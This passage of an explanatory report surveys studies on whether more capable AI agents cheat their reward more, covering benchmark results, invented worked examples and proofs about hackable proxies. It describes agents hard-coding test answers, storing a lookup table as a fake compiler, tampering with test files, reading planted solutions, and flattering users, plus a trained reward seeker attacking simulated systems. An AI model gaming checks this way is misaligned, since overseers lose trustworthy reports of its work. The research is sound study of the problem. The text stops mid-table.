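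The hack rate is less likely to be distorted in this way. An object that compares equal to everything can pass every equality test in the proxy and still fail the complete suite, so most successful exploits should score far from both cut-offs. The rise from 8% to 48% therefore probably reflects a real change in behaviour, even if not an abrupt one.

The models may also differ in whether they were instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). The paper lists the Qwen models in its size comparison as tuned, but the PRIME score of 0.62 for the 7-billion-parameter model matches the paper's figure for the untuned version. The tuned version scored 0.74. If the comparison mixed tuned and untuned models, the score for tuned models would rise only from 0.74 to 0.78 between 7 and 14 billion parameters. That would look more like a threshold somewhere below 7 billion, followed by a plateau.

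Training time is another possible cause, since all the models had the same training budget. The 14-billion-parameter model did not hack persistently until about step 164, and a smaller model might take longer. But the paper describes the smallest model as having converged, which makes this explanation less likely.

PRIME scores and hack rates both rise with model size, but one need not cause the other. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score in the wider comparison, 0.82, but a hack rate of only 0.48. An intervention on the 14-billion-parameter model gives better evidence of a causal link. Removing the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to the three kinds of understanding lowered the model's hack rate by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on ordinary coding tasks fell only from 61% to 59%.

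### When does a larger model cheat more?

A simple model shows how size can have either effect. Suppose that an agent solves a share h of its tasks honestly. On the rest it looks for an exploit and finds one with probability e. Its hack rate is then

(1 − h) × e.

A larger model usually has a higher h, which lowers the hack rate, and a higher e, which raises it.

| Invented figures | Solves honestly (h) | Finds an exploit (e) | Hack rate |
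|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, obvious exploit: small model | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Easy tasks, obvious exploit: large model | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Hard tasks, hidden exploit: small model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard tasks, hidden exploit: large model | 20% | 70% | 56% |

The large model solves more tasks honestly than the small one, whether the tasks are easy or hard. On the easy tasks, the small model already finds the exploit most of the time, so greater size mainly makes cheating unnecessary. The large model still can't solve most of the hard tasks without cheating, but it can now find the exploit.

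The image experiment resembles the first case, because even a small model can refuse to answer a question, and a larger one has less need to. The programming experiment resembles the second, because contest problems are hard and using the loopholes takes some programming knowledge.

The simple model assumes that the agent always tries to solve the task first. Training can remove that habit if cheating earns the reward more reliably. The large model in the last row earns the reward on 70% of tasks if it always tries the exploit first, but on only 20% if it always works honestly. Something similar may have happened to the 14-billion-parameter programming model, whose score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12 as hacking became dominant.

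*Countdown-Code* also found that models started cheating when their true reward stopped improving. In two of its models, cheating began as the true reward levelled off, and in two others as it dropped. The cheating may have caused the drop, so the first two cases are better evidence that models turn to cheating when they stop improving honestly.

A model that has found an exploit may be able to use it on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and concluded that convincing a faulty judge generalises more easily than solving the problems correctly. The judge may make much the same mistakes from one question to the next, while each problem needs different mathematics.

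Harder tasks don't always lead to more hacking, because difficulty can lower e as well as h. The models in *Countdown-Code* hacked less often on difficult LeetCode problems than on the simpler HumanEval problems, probably because the harder problems were also harder to cheat on.

How well the exploit is hidden has a more predictable effect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file containing the solution. The six difficulty levels ranged from leaving the file within easy reach to encrypting it and burying it among many folders. The average hack rate fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other five.

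These experiments did not vary model size and difficulty together with everything else held fixed, so the explanation fits their differing results but remains a hypothesis.

### Large graders are not always strong graders

The evaluator also affects how easily a model can find an exploit. If the evaluator makes obvious mistakes, models of every size can take advantage of them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using the same weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by this grader that three stronger graders all rejected. At all three policy sizes, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies exploited the weak grader at a similar rate to the smaller ones, but they earned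 higher scores from the stronger graders, so their answers were better overall.

Many of these exploits required little skill. In about a third of the cases across the study, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger grader was probably also the larger one, but size is a poor predictor of a grader's quality across model families. In the same paper, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference graders on 90.4% of the medical criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about 50% larger, agreed on only 61.9%, mostly because it gave credit where the others did not.

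*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 967 pairs of answers. Each pair had a good answer and a flawed one designed to appeal to a reward model, for example by citing a false authority. The table shows how often four of the models scored the good answer higher.

| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
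| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The 20-billion-parameter model did worse on average than two much smaller ones, although it beat the other five. In Liu, Bo and colleagues' figures, it did better than each of these two on six of the thirteen kinds of flaw, worse on five and the same on two. These figures don't support their statement that it did worse than both on most kinds. Its main weakness was with answers to a slightly different question from the one asked. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model was clearly better, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding for reward models trained on the same data.

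A grader's accuracy on a fixed test does not show how reliable it will remain when a policy trains against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using other Qwen3 models as judges. "Thinking" judges reasoned in writing before choosing between two stories, while "Answer-Only" judges gave only their choice. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the true reward.

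The Thinking judges agreed with this reference judge more often than the Answer-Only judges did on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak. One Thinking judge also produced a better policy partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than it did later, at 82.3%.

The effect of policy size depended on which kind of judge supplied the reward. With a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge, larger policies earned higher true scores. With a Thinking judge of the same size, the largest policy reached the highest peak but also declined first:

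| Policy size | Approximate peak with the Thinking judge |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Near the end, about step 460 |
| 4 billion | Step 320 |
| 8 billion | Step 130 |

This could mean larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. It seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, but they compared peaks by KL divergence, and a policy that changes more at each step could reach the same divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause, and their uncertainty estimates don't cover the variation between repeated training runs.

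Increasing the judge's size often helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best Answer-Only judge was the largest, with 14 billion parameters, but among the Thinking judges, the one with 8 billion did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

The advantage of the Answer-Only judges may be partly due to the reference, which was itself an Answer-Only Qwen3 model. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different Qwen3 model to compare stories from two of the matched settings, it preferred those from the Answer-Only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

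## Do the most capable AI agents cheat on their tests more or less often?

Results from released models are mixed. On some benchmarks the strongest agents have the smallest gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests, but on others newer agents cheat more than older ones. Agents that complete the same share of tasks can also cheat at very different rates, which suggests that training affects cheating more than general ability does.

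Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of capability the way the experiments on model size did, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in training as well as size.

Developers also correct their models before releasing them. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. A low cheating rate in a released model may therefore reflect how hard its developer worked to remove the behaviour. If the developers with the most capable models also do the most to remove cheating, capability will seem to reduce cheating even if it actually increases it.

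### Smaller gaps in stronger coding agents

Zhao and colleagues tested coding agents on the 30 tasks in SpecBench, which range from a data format parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had smaller average gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

The gap shrank because the held-out scores rose, while every model passed nearly all the visible tests. If all models pass about 98% of the visible tests, the gap is about 98 minus the held-out score, so ranking models by their gap is the same as ranking them by how well their software works.

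A small gap is therefore weak evidence that an agent is unwilling to cheat. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the finished programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models mostly failed by building features that worked separately but not together, and they produced fewer genuine solutions. The trend with capability mainly reflects how competent the models are.

The mixed effects of better tests also suggest that many gaps come from task difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. On several other tasks it barely changed. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks feedback, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

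The clearest deliberate exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the compiler task. It ran the visible test programs through the computer's existing compiler, then stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. In other runs too, more search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and the worst gaps often grew.

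The MMLU trend is also a limited guide to practice. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues tried. MMLU scores are only a rough measure of the ability to build large programs.

Longer tasks may offset the benefit of a stronger model. The 90th-percentile gap between proxy and true reward grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only 21% of the variation. If a new model reduced this gap by 15 points at every length, but users gave it tasks ten times as long, the gap would still grow by about 12 points on this trend.

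### Cheating rates over time

Counting deliberate cheating avoids some of this confusion with competence. In the May 2026 revision of EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues ran ten models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 154 hard programming problems, using the same simple agent program for each model. The tests matched the problem statement in 145 of the problems. In the other nine, they rejected some valid answers or contradicted the statement.

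There was no significant trend in reward hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, however, newer models and those that solved more problems hacked less often. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an unusually high rate on the 145 clear problems, but on the nine ambiguous ones, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than it did.

Such trends are hard to detect with so few cases. Gabor and colleagues also tested three developers' own coding agents on the clear problems. Claude Code hard-coded answers in three cases, Codex did so in one, and Google's Gemini CLI tampered with the test file in one. If Claude Code and Codex were equally likely to hard-code answers, four cases would still split three to one or more unevenly about 62% of the time. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

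The definition of cheating can change the measured rate by more than these differences. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, submitted rules of thumb that did not solve the problem in general for 30 of the 145 clear problems, and Codex did so for one. Gabor and colleagues classify this as undesirable behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting these submissions would raise Claude Code's rate from 2% to 23%, and Codex's from 0.7% to 1.4%.

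A fixed set of problems also becomes easier as models improve, so Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

### Similar success, different exploit rates

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models from four developers. The tasks resemble a programmer's work, such as tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program or training a predictor on messy data. Each can be solved honestly, but the agent can also take shortcuts, such as forging an intermediate file.

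In one task, the agent has to find certain entries in a large log. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the grader used, and copied the answers in two steps instead of the usual eight or so. Because its answer was correct, the run counted as a success as well as an exploit. Automatic rules flagged exploits from the record of each agent's commands and files. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, 47 were real exploits and three were borderline.

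Each task also had a harder version, with more data, tighter limits or extra checks. The shortcuts stayed the same, but an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
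| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

All 13 models exploited the hard tasks more often. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the overall pattern supports Gabor and colleagues' caution. A model with a rate near zero may start to cheat when the task becomes harder to do honestly.

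Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but o3 exploited the standard ones in nearly 12% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. How the exploit rate changes with capability also differs between developers. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, the most successful of them. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero for the two later and more successful models.

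#### Two DeepSeek models with the same foundation

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero offer the best-controlled comparison in the study. They share the same 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. V3 was then trained mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). Across all four task families, V3's rate stayed below 1%, while R1-Zero's ranged from 12.1% to 15.8%.

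The difference must come from later training, because the two models share the same size, architecture and pretraining. But the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused it. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also wasn't trained on the examples of good answers, which may have taught V3 to work in the expected way. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational.

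To separate the two causes, researchers would need at least two more versions of the model, one with both kinds of training and one with neither. They would also need to test other model families, since this comparison covers only one pair of models.

#### Capability, developer or training?

Thaman's published exploit rates for all 13 models allow a rough comparison of three explanations. The table shows how much of the variation in these rates each explanation accounts for, and how much it would account for on average if the rates were shuffled among the models.

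| Explanation | Variation accounted for | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks completed | 7% | 8% |
| Developer | 37% | 25% |
| Type of training | 77% | 8% |

"Type of training" separates five models that Thaman describes as produced mainly by reinforcement learning for reasoning (o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and R1-Zero) from the other eight. The percentages overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

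Training seems to explain these figures better than capability does, but the evidence has limits. The models' task completion rates ranged only from 76% to 88.5%, so an effect of capability would be hard to detect. Four of the five reasoning models come from OpenAI. Thaman also had to judge which group each model belonged to, because outsiders can't check how developers trained their closed models, and the exploit rates may have influenced that judgement.

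Exploit rates also depend on the environment. Thaman linked some tasks into chains in which each step used the previous step's result. Exploits rose sharply at five steps, the shortest chain that required the agent to produce something it could not check itself. In another test, Thaman removed the agents' access to the grader's files and verified each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed.

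### Newer agents and planted shortcuts

In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues gave agents an assignment that called for honest work, then planted a clue that led to a way of cheating. In one environment, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image file's metadata points to another file that holds the coordinates. An agent may notice the clue without penalty, but reading the coordinates counts as cheating.

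The researchers tested nine agents in ten categories, including mathematics, writing, games and software repair. One category measures sycophancy, which is how far an agent shifts its estimate towards what the user believes or wants. Average scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

Phan and colleagues then compared two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three from 2026 on matching examples from four tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. The cheating rate is the share of clues found multiplied by the share of found clues used. For example, an agent that finds 50% of the clues and uses half of them would cheat 25% of the time, while one that finds 90% and uses 80% of them would cheat 72% of the time. Better exploration raises only the share of clues found, so it can't fully explain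 why the newer models cheated more.

The results look less uniform in comparisons of models from the same developer. The table includes every example each model attempted, so its figures differ slightly from those in the matched comparison.

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs | 95% | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Creative writing | 95% | 35% | 53% | 100% |
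| Protein design | 5% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Professional documents | 30% | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Average | 56% | 61% | 14% | 85% |

Google's newer model cheated far more than its older one on every task. OpenAI's averages are almost the same, because a large increase in protein design and a smaller one in professional documents roughly cancel a large decrease in creative writing. With only about 20 examples per task or fewer, the five-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance.

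The design of these tasks helps explain why greater skill did not reduce cheating the way it reduced the gap in SpecBench. Many of the tasks can't reward honest work. The photograph checker accepts random coordinates unrelated to where the camera stood, and the writing checker passes only text that nearly copies another candidate's. Being better at judging photographs or writing doesn't help an agent pass, so the cheating rates depend almost entirely on whether the agent finds the shortcut and is willing to take it. The contradictory tests of Zhong and colleagues are similar, and more capable models also generally cheated more on them. One difference is that Phan and colleagues tried to make honest success appear possible.

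#### Effects of wording and software

A one-sentence instruction can change the ranking of models. Phan and colleagues repeated the tests after telling the models either to solve the problem independently and submit their own work, or simply "Don't cheat!"

| Model | Original wording | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
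| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Under the original wording, GPT-6 Astra cheated more than Meta's Muse Spark, but with either reminder it cheated the least of the four models. How Astra compares with the other models therefore depends on whether users spell out the rule.

The software that connects a model to its tools, called a harness, also affects the rates. Muse Spark's average, excluding the sycophancy category, was 41.6% in Meta's own harness and 96.6% in a general one. GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, at 51.7% and 49.2%. A comparison that runs each model in its developer's own harness is therefore partly a comparison of harnesses.

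A capable model might also recognise a test of honesty and behave better during it. Phan and colleagues found no sign of this in what the agents wrote. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected such a test and in 62.3% of the others. These figures don't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because finding obvious bait may both make an agent suspicious and give it a chance to cheat. Agents may also suspect a test without saying so.

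### Differences between developers

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models had the lowest hacking rates. The five it names, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had rates between 0.7% and 9.5%.

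iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, 0.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both hacked in 4.1% of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that Grok and Gemini, which are closed models, did worse than even the low-ranked open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which anyone can download and run. Gray Swan's announcement gives a slightly different minimum, possibly because it used a different selection or version of the results.

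The benchmark has 25 scenarios. A hack rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs, because one hack in 25 runs would be 4%. Repeating the runs makes the estimate for these scenarios more precise, but they cover only a small part of what agents do. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control over the findings.

The two benchmarks agree about some models and disagree about others:

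| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Between 0.7% and 9.5% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Opus 5.5 does well on both CheatBench and Gray Swan's scenarios, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do badly on both. GPT-6 Astra does well on one and ranks in the middle on the other. The effect of wording on Astra could explain this difference if Gray Swan's scenarios state the rules more explicitly than CheatBench's do.

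The top seven places suggest that the developer matters, but OpenAI and Anthropic also make some of the most capable models. Adding a capability index to the ranking would not show whether ability or training was the reason, since the leading developers' models could score high on the index and hack rarely in either case. A better test compares models of equal ability from different developers, as with o3 and Opus 4.5, or models from one developer that differ in ability.

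Among the nine agents in CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 47% and GPT-6 Sol 72%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% and Claude Fable 5.1 46%. These differences of 25 and 35 points between models from the same company show that the developer's name is a poor predictor too. Fable 5.1 cheated on 90% of the drawing tasks and all of the professional document tasks, while Opus 5.5 cheated on none of them.

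### Cheating can inflate the measure of capability

To compare capability with cheating, researchers have to measure capability separately from cheating, which can be difficult. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

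The difference can be this large even if the model doesn't cheat on most tasks. In the invented example below, the model cheats in fewer than half of its runs at every length.

| Length of task | Honest success | Cheating | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 hours | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| 300 hours | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The model succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks if cheating counts as failure, and on 300-hour tasks if it counts as success. The gap is this large because honest success declines slowly as tasks get longer, and the model cheats in many of the cases where it no longer succeeds honestly.

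Whether evaluators count cheating as success or failure can create a trend where none exists. If they count it as success, models that cheat more will look more capable, and capability will seem to increase cheating. Counting it as failure lowers those models' scores and may reverse the trend. Undetected cheating counts as success under either rule, so weak detection biases the results toward showing that more capable models cheat more.

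*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar problem with SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If this is right, a success rate of 70% would mean that Claude worked out the solution itself in only about 26% of the tasks.

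The same report also shows how poorly an exploit rate on one benchmark predicts behaviour on another. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had an exploit rate of zero on Thaman's standard tasks. Opus 4.6 may have been more willing to cheat, but the tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the model.

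### Training one model to seek reward

An experiment can avoid many of these difficulties by changing how a single model is trained. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in environments with deliberate flaws that it could exploit for reward. According to Phan and colleagues, the trained agents even attacked other organisations' systems in simulated tests to obtain higher rewards.

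The underlying model stayed the same, so a larger network or a different base model can't explain this change. The result supports the reading of Thaman's DeepSeek comparison in which later training strongly affects the disposition to cheat. The experiment doesn't fully isolate disposition, though, because reinforcement learning can also teach a model new skills. The researchers chose flawed environments to produce this behaviour, so the result shows that such training can produce it, but not how often ordinary training does.

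For language models in general, the evidence doesn't yet support a single estimate of how capability affects cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety but calculated no combined effect, because the studies used incompatible tests, graders and definitions of failure. It describes the relationship between capability scores and the robustness of safety measures as "under-characterized". It recommends reporting a model's capability, its behaviour under test and its developer's openness separately, so that a high score on one does not hide a weakness in another.

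## Why can a more capable agent do worse on the true reward?

A more capable agent can carry out more policies and is better at finding the one that earns the most proxy reward. If that policy does badly on the true reward, the extra capability causes harm. Theorists have shown that almost every imperfect proxy makes this possible. Harm becomes inevitable only under stronger assumptions, such as that the agent maximises the proxy perfectly, or that whatever the proxy leaves out competes for resources with what it measures.

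### Selecting on random errors

The mildest fault in a proxy is random error unrelated to the quality of the output. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, according to Gao and colleagues' formula. Capability here is the number of outputs the agent can compare. If both variances are 1, the expected true reward is half the proxy score. The best of 10 outputs, ranked by proxy score, then has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average true reward of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between proxy and true reward more than doubles, but the true reward also more than doubles.

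Normally distributed errors can't explain why the true reward falls in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves, but rare, very large errors might. In the next example, the true reward is still normally distributed with a variance of 1. The proxy is exactly right for 99.9% of outputs and overrates the rest by 10 points, whatever their quality.

| Outputs compared | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
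|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 7.69 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 11.50 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 12.51 | 2.51 |

An agent that searches through 100 outputs seldom finds one that the proxy overrates. If it searches through 1,000, it usually finds one and picks it, even if the output is mediocre. With a much larger search, the agent finds so many overrated outputs that some of them are also good, and the true reward recovers.

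Random errors can therefore make the true reward fall from its peak. But as long as the errors are independent of quality, the selected output is never worse on average than one picked at random, because raising an output's quality can only improve its chance of selection. The car that stops on the ramp does far worse than an ordinary driver. We can explain a result like that only if the proxy's errors depend on what the agent does.

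### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. They make no assumption about random errors.

In this framework, capability is the set of policies the agent can carry out. Adding policies to the set can introduce a pair that the two rewards rank differently, but it can't remove one. A proxy that is safe for a weak agent can therefore become hackable for a stronger one, and a hackable proxy stays hackable as the agent becomes more capable.

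"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, designers can safely omit details if all the omitted ones together matter no more than any single one they include.

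Even the first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the kitchen every day, it earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it instead cleans only the attic, and only on half of the days, it averages 0.5 on both. The switch raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

This happens in general because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. An agent that can randomise can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction. Unless the proxy and true rewards rank all policies the same way, or one of them is constant, some small shift will raise one and lower the other.

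Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds among policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed margin of the maximum, and among nearly deterministic policies. Designers therefore can't assume that hacking is limited to policies too poor or too erratic for training to produce.

The result changes if the agent has only a finite number of policies. For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In the proof, gradually changing the true reward until two policies first tie produces such a proxy. In a very large set, the first tie would probably come after a tiny change, so this proxy would be almost the same as the true reward and just as hard to specify.

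Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true one, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Training on the proxy would almost never find such a policy. The definition also doesn't account for the order in which training finds policies, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. This is consistent with the Riverraid results, where larger networks earned more true reward on a proxy that some agents exploited.

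### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a situation in which optimising a proxy must eventually do harm. A person values several features of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and all the features draw on the same limited resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the agent could increase its proxy reward by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources on a feature the proxy measures, so the state would not be final.

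For example, suppose a software agent divides a ten-hour day between writing code and checking it. The true utility is ln(hours writing) + ln(hours checking), so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only the hours spent writing.

| Hours writing (proxy) | Hours checking | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
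| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the agent was spending too much time on checking. Once the agent spends more than five hours on writing, further optimisation does harm, and past eight hours the team is worse off than if the agent had never changed its routine.

The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted feature can go. If a rule guaranteed three hours of checking, the agent would end with seven hours of writing and a true utility of 3.04, still higher than at the start. According to a NeurIPS review of the paper (2020), the theorem is that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if some part of the space of outcomes is arbitrarily bad.

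Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an exact condition for guaranteed harm. The feasible states above any given level of true utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means no feasible amount of the other features can make up for an unlimited loss of one. If the condition holds and an omitted feature can go low enough, optimisation will lower true utility to any level. In the example, no amount of code written in ten hours can compensate for checking time that approaches zero.

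Capability can mean several things in this model, and they have different effects:

- Optimising further moves the agent down the table, which helps at first and then harms.
- Finer control lets it push the omitted feature lower. Reducing the minimum checking time from 0.1 to 0.01 hours costs 2.29 points.
- More resources help slightly. With a 20-hour day and 0.1 hours of checking, true utility is 0.69 instead of −0.01.

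An agent that simply works faster is therefore less of a concern here than one that optimises more thoroughly.

Giving a feature too little weight is also much less harmful than omitting it. If the proxy were ln(hours writing) + 0.2 ln(hours checking), the agent would spend 8.33 hours writing and 1.67 checking, for a true utility of 2.63. This may help explain why three of the four misweighted proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as networks grew. But this result depends on diminishing returns, which make checking very valuable when the agent does little of it. If the proxy were hours writing plus 0.2 times hours checking, the agent would stop checking altogether.

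Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only environments with diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs. It also requires the features to compete. The features in Riverraid did not compete, because better steering improved several of them at once.

### Why the true reward turns

Unlike the last two results, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the path that training takes. It uses geometry to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls.

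A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces like a cube or pyramid, but usually with many more dimensions. Each corner represents a policy that never acts at random.

A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between two directions shows how much the rewards disagree. At zero degrees, they rank all policies identically. (Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing any part of a reward that can't affect the ranking.)

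Steepest ascent moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy itself. If the direction of the true reward is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path meets a face and turns to follow it in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. This new direction may lower the true reward.

In an invented example, an assistant answers a user's question with probability x and flatters the user with probability y. The two choices are independent, so the possible policies fill a square. The proxy, a user rating, is x + 0.2y, and the true reward is x − 0.5y. The assistant starts by making both choices at random.

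| Stage | Answers (x) | Flatters (y) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
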